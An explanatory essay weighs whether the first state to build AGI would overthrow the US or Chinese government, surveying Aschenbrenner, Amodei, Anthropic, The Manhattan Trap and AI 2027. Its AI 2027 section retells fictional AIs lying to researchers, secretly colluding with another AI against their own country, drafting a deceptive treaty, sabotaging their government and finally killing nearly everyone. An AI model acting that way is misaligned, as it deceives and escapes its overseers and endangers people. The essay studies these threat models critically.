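# The US–China AI race: would the first state to build AGI overthrow the other's government?

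## The question and the steps a yes requires

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and many officials and writers, especially in Washington, describe them as rivals in a race. Some expect the race to end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work, and believe that whichever state built it first could do as it liked with the other. The question is whether that state would overthrow the other's government. This would mean the United States ending the rule of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), or China ending constitutional government in the United States.

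The answer matters long before anyone builds AGI, because leaders act on what they expect. A government that thinks it will be removed if it comes second has very little reason to slow down. It will see six months of safety testing as time given to its rival, and it will suspect that a treaty is a trap. The rival sees it hurrying and concludes that it, too, would be removed if it came second.

American leaders have already voiced something like this belief. At a chip factory in Arizona in December 2026, President Donald Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to the transcript in RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026). "SI" is short for "super intelligence", his name for AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, by the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), quotes an interview in which Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that it is "game over" if the United States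 does not win in AI. Neither man said what would happen to the loser, and Bessent's worry was partly about engineered disease. Ferguson calls Beijing's fear of an American lead rational, and thinks that President Xi Jinping might reasonably suppose that the United States will strike before China has finished arming. If Xi does believe this, he could start a war even if the belief is false.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

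Authors set different thresholds for AGI, so two of them can agree on what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Superintelligence is a higher threshold, meaning AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as AI systems that surpass humanity "in all strategically relevant activities". That definition suits this question better than most, because a machine that wrote superb novels but could not design a weapon or break into a network would have little effect on the balance of power.

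The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" much more loosely. After the US–China summit of September 2026, the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When Trump says that America leads in superintelligence, he means today's AI industry.

An intelligence explosion might carry a developer from AGI to superintelligence. This is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs because AI systems do the research that improves AI. AI research is intellectual work, so an AGI could do it by definition. Its owner could run thousands of copies around the clock to design a successor, which would be a better researcher and could then work on the next one. If each round takes less time than the one before, capability rises steeply within months. But each improvement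 may be harder to find than the last, or a shortage of compute (the chips and data centres on which the copies run their experiments) may delay the research. In either case, progress is slower and AGI stays near human level for a good while.

The value of a lead depends largely on whether AGI sets off an intelligence explosion. A country six months behind would remain only six months behind without one, but could otherwise face AI far more capable than its own. Most of the strong claims about conquest are about superintelligence, and AGI matters in them as a step towards it.

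The strongest claim is of a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The summary in the Oxford Martin School's listing of the book gives the premise that humans dominate other animals because our brains are cleverer, so a machine with a better brain than ours could also become very powerful. Whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the era. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing now. Domination also differs from the ability to destroy, since the United States and Russia can each destroy the other and neither dominates. The entry says domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction,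 because a dominant power may have to be safe from every attack, present and future.

The usual candidate for a state that held such an advantage is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Readers debated this case in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One participant thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and building more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have defeated it. These are guesses about a war that never happened, but they show that people can disagree about whether even a very large advantage was decisive. KatjaGrace commented that a country that already made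 up a large fraction of the world might have managed to dominate it, but that a small group inside that country would have found it hard. A state that built AGI would likewise start with far more resources than a laboratory would.

### Five steps

For the first state with AGI to overthrow the other's government by means of it, five things have to be true.

1. A state, and not only a company, controls the first AGI. A company has no army and no foreign policy. The government must own the system, direct its builders, or be able to take it over in time.
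2. The AGI arrives with a lead that lasts. A lead is the time by which one country's best AI is ahead of the other's, and it has to hold long enough for the leader to turn software into usable power. A rival that copies or steals the system within weeks is hardly behind at all.
3. The lead defeats the rival's defences, nuclear weapons included. Both countries keep nuclear forces intended to survive an attack and retaliate, which strategists call a second-strike capability. The leader would have to find, disable or intercept very nearly all of them.
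4. The leader's government chooses to replace the rival's government, when it could settle for less.
5. The leader still controls its own AI, and the attempt succeeds. An AI that has slipped out of its owner's control wins nothing for the owner, and a government can defeat a foreign army without managing to install a regime that survives.

A state would be able to overthrow its rival's government if it controlled the AI, held a lasting lead and had overcome its rival's deterrent. Whether its leaders would want to do so and whether they would succeed are separate questions.

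Barnett and Scher give a similar list for a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI. The project would have to keep its lead, avoid war, avoid losing control of the AI, and turn better AI into a decisive advantage over everyone else. They judge some of these so difficult that the project would be unacceptably dangerous. However, their list has no counterpart to the fourth step. The project's goal is unilateral control over AI development worldwide, which the United States could in principle gain while the CCP stayed in power.

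The atomic monopoly is the obvious reason not to skip the fourth step. Ferguson compares the present with those four years and finds it striking that the United States restrained itself and did not try to remove Stalin. But this is one case, and if the sceptic in the reading group was right, the United States could not have removed him without unacceptable losses. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a state is holding back or is unable to act. Leaders also have to choose before they know whether the weapons will work. Another member of the group observed that the United States would probably have declined a bet with even odds of world hegemony and its own destruction. So any doubt about whether AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent makes an attempt less likely.

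How much does it matter that there are five steps and not one? The chance of the whole is the product

P(overthrow) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅,

where each p is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have held. The figures below are arithmetic, not a forecast.

| Chance of each step, given the ones before | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 3% |
| 80% | about 33% |
| 87% | about 50% |
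| 90% for four steps, 10% for one | about 7% |

Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance should still think the overthrow unlikely, because it requires all five. If the steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 87% for the overthrow to be as likely as not. A single unlikely step makes the overthrow unlikely, even if the other four are nearly certain. A reader who assumes that a state controls the first AGI can drop p₁. The probability of overthrow is then about 6% if each remaining step has a 50% chance, and about 41% if each has an 80% chance.

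People who break a scenario into steps tend to estimate the probability of each step from today's conditions, which makes their estimates too low. The third step, for example, assumes that a state already controls an AGI and has kept its lead. In most scenarios where that has happened, AI is very powerful, and a nuclear deterrent is more likely to fail than it seems today. The steps also cover only a deliberate overthrow by means of an AI lead. Governments fall for other reasons, such as a lost war or an economic collapse, and a race could cause either.

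The probability of a yes has to be estimated separately for each country, and the two estimates may differ. Ferguson thinks the United States is likely to reach AGI first, since China lags in advanced chips and in the performance of its frontier models (the most capable models of their day). That makes a lasting lead more likely for the United States. But a one-party state like China might find it easier to take control of a company's AGI.

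### What a winner could do short of overthrow

"Winning" the race can mean many things besides replacing the rival's government. The mildest use of a large lead is coercion on a particular issue. For example, the leading state might use threats to make its rival give way on the status of Taiwan, but the rival's government would stay in power.

Containment goes further, because the leader holds the rival below some level of power, for instance by denying it chips or forbidding it to build AI past a certain point. The control over AI development that Barnett and Scher describe would be an example. *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, did the most to popularise the idea of a decisive American lead. Even Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, much as it backed the rules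 against the spread of nuclear weapons.

A leader in AI might also get to set global rules for the technology, including for third countries. The two governments already disagree about what those rules should be. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology, while Xi has been promoting open-source AI and international cooperation, with help for developing countries. If one position prevails because its sponsor has the better AI, that state will have won a real victory without overthrowing the other's government.

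In the last of these outcomes, a government could use AI to make itself impossible to remove at home. Aschenbrenner describes how a dictator might do this with robotic police that never mutiny and AI systems that check each citizen for dissent. He presents this as a reason to fear a Chinese victory, but a government may not need to win the race to police its own population this way. An AGI that arrived a year late might be enough, and a regime entrenched by it would be harder for an outsider to topple. Barnett and Scher also list authoritarian power grabs among the risks of an American project.

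Any of these would make Trump's "whoever wins SI wins" true in some sense. So evidence that the leading state could coerce or contain its rival is not evidence that it could overthrow the rival's government, let alone that it would.

### How the race reached this point

- In July 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan that aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
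- In October 2022 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that limited China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them.
- In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, which argued that the survival of the free world depends on reaching superintelligence first.
- In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI.
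- In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models on several tests and whose trained parameters anyone could download.
- In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported.
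- In November 2026 the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, by Bessent's account, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it.

### Three views

Writers who accept that AGI is possible disagree about how a US–China race to build it would end. Some, including Aschenbrenner, argue that the first state to reach superintelligence could impose its political system on the other, so the United States has to win. Others reply that racing to win is self-defeating because it makes war and loss of control over the AI more likely. A third group doubts that AGI would decide the contest, since a lead may be short, states take time to turn new technology into power, and nuclear weapons would still deter attack.

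## The view that the first to superintelligence could impose its political system

Writers who expect superintelligence to settle the contest mainly argue that the first state to have it could do what it liked to its rival, and they want that state to be a democracy. They write much less about whether it would remove the rival's government. The two best-known advocates of an American lead, Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, both want the winner to offer its rival terms. The fullest account of an actual overthrow is a work of fiction by a group of forecasters, who do not recommend it.

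### Decades of military research in a few years

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a state with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each smarter than the best human scientist, and could set them to work on weapons. He thinks a century of military progress might then fit into less than a decade. At that speed, an army that began the twentieth century with horses and rifles would have modern tanks within a couple of years, supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that, and stealth aircraft and precision weapons a couple of years later still.

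A rival that was late to all this would have to fight with old equipment. Aschenbrenner's evidence that old equipment loses is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also had plenty of time to dig in, and an attacker normally needs three to five times the defender's numbers to shift an entrenched army. The ground war lasted 100 hours. He gives these losses:

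| | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 292 | 20,000 to 50,000 |
| Tanks lost | 31 | over 3,000 |

He puts the gap in military technology at 20 to 30 years. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. An Iraqi engineer could have understood all of it, so by this argument a superintelligence would not have to invent anything miraculous for its owner to win easily.

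Aschenbrenner then claims that a lead of one, two or three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage over Iraq. He does not explain how to convert such a lead into a gap in military technology. If AI makes military research s times faster than normal, and the rival follows the same path L years behind, the rival's technology is about s × L years out of date. The table shows how large s has to be for a given lead to produce a gap as large as the one in the Gulf War.

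| Lead | Speed-up needed for a 20-year gap | Speed-up needed for a 30-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80 times | 120 times |
| 1 year | 20 times | 30 times |
| 2 years | 10 times | 15 times |
| 3 years | about 7 times | 10 times |

A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal rate. At that rate, a lead of two to three years produces the Gulf War gap of 20 to 30 years, but a lead of one year, the lower end of his range, produces a gap of only ten. For a one-year lead to produce the Gulf War gap, research would have to go two or three times faster than in his illustration.

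The formula also assumes that the leader can build weapons as fast as its AI designs them. The coalition had spent years manufacturing its equipment and training people to use it. Aschenbrenner answers that AI will solve robotics, and that robots can then build factories to make more robots. He thinks it plausible that the leader's economy would grow by tens of percent a year and dwarf its rival's within a decade at most, producing enough for millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. But a decade is much longer than the leads he has in mind. An economy that grows by 30% a year is about 1.7 times its original size after two years. That growth is enormous by ordinary standards, but it is not obviously enough to overwhelm China, which he himself considers better than the United States at building things.

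Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast. The Gulf War comparison doesn't establish this, because a three-month lead would match the coalition's technological lead over Iraq only if research ran about a hundred times faster than normal. He argues instead that a few months could separate AI at roughly human level from AI far above it, and that the first systems far above it might win before anyone had built a new arsenal. They might shut down the enemy's armed forces by hacking, or threaten every opposing leader with a small swarm of drones. This is the most speculative part of his case, and he qualifies it with "perhaps", but it is also the part that matters most if the two countries turn out to be close together. The comparison with Iraq has another gap, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner has to add the claim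 that superintelligence could probably disarm a nuclear power.

Even if he is right about all of this, the Gulf War is a poor precedent for overthrowing a government. The coalition won one of the most lopsided victories of the twentieth century, but its goal was to free Kuwait, and it decided not to go on to Baghdad. Saddam Hussein so remained in power for another twelve years, until the United States fought a separate war to remove him in 2003.

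### A permanent dictatorship or an offer of terms

Aschenbrenner's main fear is that the winner will be a dictator whom nobody can ever remove. Earlier dictatorships all ended, but he thinks robotic police and AI surveillance could remove nearly every threat to such a ruler, so a defeat might be permanent. He writes that he trusts democracy because it can find and correct its own mistakes. His argument does not rest on American values being superior, and he says he does not know what the right values are.

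Aschenbrenner's argument concerns what a dictator could do. He is unsure what China's leaders would do, writing, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP". He allows that the Party might behave responsibly even with superintelligence and leave other countries alone. But he also points to its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, its threats against Taiwan and its pursuit of a China-centred world order. Most of this record concerns people whom the Party regards as its own subjects. It is good evidence that a victorious Party would take Taiwan and tighten its grip at home, but weaker evidence that it would replace the American government. Aschenbrenner argues that no one should risk finding out, which is reasonable given the stakes but is not a forecast that China would overthrow that government.

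He also writes that anyone who holds this power, Americans included, will find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition. He places his hope in the constitutional limits that the founders of the United States designed.

His plan for an American victory is fairly restrained. He wants the United States and its allies to have a lead of about two years, so that they can use part of it for safety if necessary, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. A lead of two months would be too short for any pause. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he wants it to offer China a deal. China would accept rules against the spread of superintelligence and norms for its safe use. In exchange, it would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the United States would not interfere in its affairs. He favors this offer because a government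 with nothing left to lose might attack.

So the Party still governs China at the end of Aschenbrenner's plan. The plan's weak point is that Chinese leaders might not believe the guarantee. He dismisses an arms-control treaty between equals because either could cheat, race ahead and become unstoppable, but his own deal comes when one country already is. China would have to trust a future American president, with an even larger advantage, to keep a promise that nobody could enforce. If Chinese leaders do not, the offer will not prevent the attack it is meant to prevent.

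### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Anthropic makes the Claude models and competes directly with Chinese AI companies, so Amodei has a commercial stake in the race as well as a close view of it. He writes about "powerful AI", which is a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI. He defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

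In October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure the supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up competition with the democracies in order to receive the benefits and avoid a war with a superior enemy.

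Taken literally, the bargain requires the adversary to give up the contest and lets it keep its government. But the outcome Amodei most hopes for is an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and he expects the change inside autocracies to come from their own citizens. The democracies would use their better AI to open information channels that no dictator could block. Dissidents could carry an AI adviser with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia. Amodei presents all this tentatively. He expects a long fight and does not predict that democracy will win it. He also recalls that American policymakers once wrongly believed that trade would liberalise China.

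It is unclear whether this strategy is a plan to overthrow the CCP. If Chinese citizens removed the Party by themselves, it would not be foreign-imposed regime change. But if they used tools that foreign governments had designed to get past the Party's censors, the Party would see little difference between that and covert action. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark reports that Amodei calls the strategy the entente, while others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Tegmark opposes the strategy and does not name these people, so his report is weak evidence of what anyone intends. It does suggest that an outsider could easily mistake a plan to isolate China for a plan to break it.

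Amodei's much darker sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is a 38-page essay that appeared on 26 January 2026 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Amodei imagines that one country's military owns the country of geniuses and that no other country has an equivalent. He compares the contest that follows to a war between humans and mice. The owner could field millions or billions of armed drones under AI control, break into most of the world's computers and read what people write to each other. It could also influence foreign populations through AI companions that had known them for years, and take strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". He adds that surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country, in which case the victim would never have a clear moment to fight back.

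Amodei argues that a country under attack could defend itself with its own drones and cyberdefences only if comparably powerful AI ran them. He worries about a "runaway advantage", in which an intelligence explosion carries the leader further ahead before anyone can catch up. A country that was a year behind might then never be able to defend itself.

The January essay also comes closer than the first one to an argument for removing autocracies. Amodei wants democracies to give AI to their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A coalition that was predominant in AI could contain autocratic governments and limit what they did to their own people. He then raises a stronger position, that autocracy may be unacceptable once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution. He describes this as a position one could hold,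 in a passage about building international norms, and he does not propose war there. Still, a government that believed it would find it hard to justify leaving the Party in power in return for good behaviour.

He also worries about democracies. He lists them second among the actors who might use AI to seize power, after the CCP and before AI companies. He thinks democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether.

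### Anthropic's race without a finish line

Anthropic's official documents focus on chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company in December, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant factor within American control that could let the CCP close the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, says the United States may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stops chip smuggling, closes off Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and prevents distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

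The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has done these things, and China will not match the new American models until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI. Democracies write the rules for the technology, their networks are harder to hack, and the size of the American advantage deters aggression. The United States has leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the second, Washington has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China has adopted AI faster than America, its hackers have got into more critical infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres have spread through poorer countries.

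Neither government falls in either version. Anthropic wants a lead so that democracies can get "favorable terms with authoritarian states", which assumes those states still exist. The paper objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It describes a contest that continues indefinitely, in which the quality of a country's models matters most, but a country with slightly worse AI could still come out ahead by using it more widely.

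Anthropic expects less than Aschenbrenner does from a lead of almost the same length. He thinks a couple of years' lead in superintelligence would mean complete dominance, while Anthropic thinks a lead of one to two years in frontier models would mean leverage. They may differ partly because Aschenbrenner is describing the world after an intelligence explosion and Anthropic is describing 2028. Anthropic may also be being tactful, since it hopes for talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and publishing a plan for domination could jeopardize them.

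But the paper's own reasoning makes it hard to accept that the race has no finish line. It argues that compute lets a company run more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that better models then help to build their successors, so an advantage in chips becomes a durable lead. Amodei's January essay describes the same runaway advantage in stronger language. If this process has no limit, the follower will at some point lose any chance of catching up, and that point is in effect a finish line. A 24-month lead would give only temporary leverage if the process slows down. The case for a decisive advantage requires a process without limit, and Anthropic does not commit itself to either possibility.

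In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the measures Anthropic had been asking for, such as transparency laws and export controls, were no longer enough. He cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as proof that frontier AI had become a serious danger to cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he still wanted tighter controls on chips and a coalition of democracies that shared supply chains and denied them to adversaries.

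In September 2026 he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which, according to the news agency ANI, proposed that AI companies take in outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. In January he had said he was sceptical of most kinds of international cooperation on AI, though he saw some chance of it on biological weapons and wanted an international taboo against the worst abuses of powerful AI. The general call for countries to cooperate was at least a change of emphasis, but it did not necessarily mean he had stopped wanting a US lead. A country that slows down alone uses up part of its lead, so it can slow down for longer with a lead of 24 months than with a lead of three. The United States needs less of a lead the more it can persuade China to slow down too.

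### An overthrow written out in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the story that the essayists leave out. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next. The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-4 is doing most of the company's research. It has also become misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend, and researchers catch it lying to them. DeepCent, which the Chinese state has backed since 2026 and which has benefited from the theft of an earlier OpenBrain model, is only a few months behind. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings.

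In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain soon shuts Agent-4 down and replaces it with a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. The United States loses its lead as a result, and by December 2027 OpenBrain and DeepCent are level. The President regains the advantage by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make the five companies trailing OpenBrain close their AGI projects and sell it most of their chips. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share.

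By February 2028, the extra compute has begun to make a difference. OpenBrain's AI multiplies the speed of research by 200, so one week brings as much algorithmic progress as 200 weeks without AI. DeepCent's multiplier is 150. The slowdown that American cyberattacks cause the Chinese project has also grown from about 25% to 40%, partly because DeepCent has to put so much effort into defence. If the 40% comes on top of the difference in multipliers, DeepCent is advancing at less than half of OpenBrain's speed.

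The American AI sets out three options for the President:

- The United States can hold its AI back, in which case China will overtake it and gain an overwhelming advantage.
- It can race, and build up enough strength to crush China militarily or destroy it from within. China may notice and go to war first, perhaps with nuclear weapons.
- It can make a deal that gives each country most of what it wants.

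The President decides to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose", a phrase from the investor Marc Andreessen. He reasons that China may not fight, and that if it does, he can probably make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. Both countries fill special economic zones with robot factories and build robot armies.

The war does not happen, because China's own AI betrays the country. DeepCent had no time to replace its model with a safer one, so its superintelligence, DeepCent-2, is misaligned and does not care about China. In July 2028 it secretly offers the American AI a bargain. The American AI would get most of the resources of outer space and a free hand on Earth, and DeepCent-2 would get the rest. For a few percent more of the resources, DeepCent-2 would also let the Americans replace the Chinese government with a puppet state. The two systems draft a generous peace treaty as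 cover. Beijing believes the treaty is genuine, while the White House gets an accurate report of the whole conversation. Both countries then install new chips that can run only an AI built to enforce the secret terms.

The Party falls about two years later. Pro-democracy protests spread across China around 2030, and the Party's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. Drones support a bloodless coup, which is followed by elections. The two superintelligences had been planning this for years. Similar things happen elsewhere, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations and obviously controlled by the US.

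In the story, both countries have superintelligence by the middle of 2028, so this is not a case of the first country to build it conquering the second. China loses because it has lost control of its own AI, and its nuclear weapons are useless because its leaders do not know that anyone is attacking them. If DeepCent-2 had been loyal, the President would have faced a nuclear-armed state with its own superintelligence and robot army, and the story would have needed another way to bring down the Party. The plot therefore depends on the American company solving alignment within a few months while the Chinese company fails to. American superiority in compute contributes to that failure by leaving DeepCent no time to be careful, and it makes the terms of the bargain more favourable, but it does not defeat China by itself.

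The American government is also at risk in this ending. Ten to twenty executives and officials control the AI, and Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it plausible either that the group would return this power to democratic institutions or that it would keep it. If the group kept it, constitutional government in the United States would end at about the same time as the Party's rule in China.

In the race ending, the committee keeps using the misaligned AI, Agent-4, which builds a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. With DeepCent three months behind, China's leader understands that the United States may soon be able to cause regime change in China easily, and he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. The President refuses because the United States is winning. Each country's AI then frightens its own government with reports of the other's weapons, and both governments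 hand more and more of their armed forces over to AI. In 2029 the two systems arrange a peace that is really a deal between themselves. In mid-2030 the AI that results from this deal kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and neither government survives.

AI 2027 concludes in its website summary that a race to superintelligence will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender", because the leader gains a decisive advantage by default and the countries behind it will foresee this and try to prevent it. On this reasoning, a government may fall without being attacked if it prefers surrender to war.

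Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in an appendix that the scenario is a forecast, not a recommendation. They do not endorse many of the actions in either ending. They think the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about how easily people could align an AI, and they call it a best guess at how humanity might muddle through with a lot of luck. Such a detailed story can show that a chain of events is coherent, but each added detail makes the whole less likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that much of it is guesswork, and that AI progress during 2027 could be about five times slower or faster than they describe. At a fifth of the speed, China would have years to respond to the American build-up, rather than months as in the scenario.

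## The view that racing to win defeats its own purpose

Some opponents of the race agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence would decide the contest between the United States and China, and think this is a reason not to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, without trying to show, that superintelligence is near and would be decisive, and works out what else follows from these and the other premises of the case for racing.

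One premise is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. AI would have to improve very abruptly for this to happen, because if it improved gradually, other countries would keep up, or would see what was coming and interfere. The other premise is that governments act to protect their own survival and understand all this, since they would not be racing for the advantage if they had not noticed it.

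Anyone who rejects these premises avoids the conclusion that racing defeats its own purpose, but also gives up most of the reason to race. The argument does little to weaken Anthropic's more modest hope that a lead of a year or two would give democracies leverage. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

### War, loss of control and the end of democracy

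A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent once its rival finishes an AI project has a strong motive to stop the project. Katzke and Futerman think China might risk a limited attack on American data centres and chip factories, in the hope that the United States would not answer with all-out nuclear war. They consider three ways in which the United States could race without running this risk:

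- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing either, and the United States would have nobody to beat.
- The United States might hide how far it had got. This would be very hard, because the project would need huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers, any of whom might talk. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
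- China might expect to win the race itself, and so prefer finishing to fighting. That requires a close race, in which neither country has time to spare for safety.

This last possibility is the biggest problem for Aschenbrenner. He wants a long lead for the sake of safety, but the longer the lead, the less China has to gain by waiting. Chinese spies could erase the lead by copying the American system, but if they can't copy it, China has more reason to use force. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose racing, but they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

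A country that avoided war might still lose control of its AI, so that people could no longer stop it from acting in ways they had not intended. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it would be both worse and more likely if AI could give a country a decisive advantage. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. And it would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for any rival to follow, which would leave its developers very little time to check whether the methods that controlled one version still controlled the next. A race shortens that time further, because time spent on control lets the rival gain ground.

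Losing control of such a system would clearly be a disaster, but it is uncertain whether speed makes that more likely. If AI can do decades of weapons research in a few years, it may also be able to speed up research on control, and Aschenbrenner's plan depends on this. But people would then be relying on AI systems to help them check AI systems before they knew which ones to trust.

A country might avoid war and keep control of its AI, and still lose its democracy. Whoever gave the AI its orders would be more powerful than any other country and than everyone else at home. Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitution to keep that power in check. Katzke and Futerman reply that constitutional government works by limiting any one source of power, and they doubt that any limits would hold against one this large. They add that an AI developed in a race would be built hastily and secretly, without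 any say for the public.

This objection applies mainly to the United States, since the CCP has no liberal democracy to lose. Chinese leaders might worry instead that a general or the head of a company would use the AI to replace them. That would give them a reason to keep the AI under close personal control, but not necessarily a reason not to build it.

### What a lone winner would gain

A country may still have reason to go ahead despite these dangers, because its rival might do so anyway. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, because building carries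 a 10% risk and stopping carries a 20% risk.

The example leaves out the other dangers. If building also brought a separate 10% risk of a ruinous war, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, and adding even a small risk of a coup would then make stopping safer. Stopping would also be safer, even with no risk of war, if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5%.

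To show how each government's choice depends on the other's, suppose that each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Katzke and Futerman's argument gives this order:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Each government prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q. The two are equal when q is one half, so a government does better on average by holding back if its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

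Now suppose a government would rather win alone than have nobody build superintelligence, so racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. Holding back is then worth 1 + 2q and racing 2 + 2q, so racing is better by one point whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. The two games differ only in whether a lone winner would be better off than if nobody had built superintelligence, which is what advocates and opponents of racing disagree about.

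The figure of one half comes from spacing the ranks evenly. Katzke and Futerman instead assign a payoff of 10 to mutual restraint and 1 to a mutual race. They must intend 2 for a country that races alone and 0 for one that holds back alone, although their printed table reverses these. With those payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees even a one in nine chance that its rival will. They think the real threshold is low because a mutual race would be so much worse than mutual restraint.

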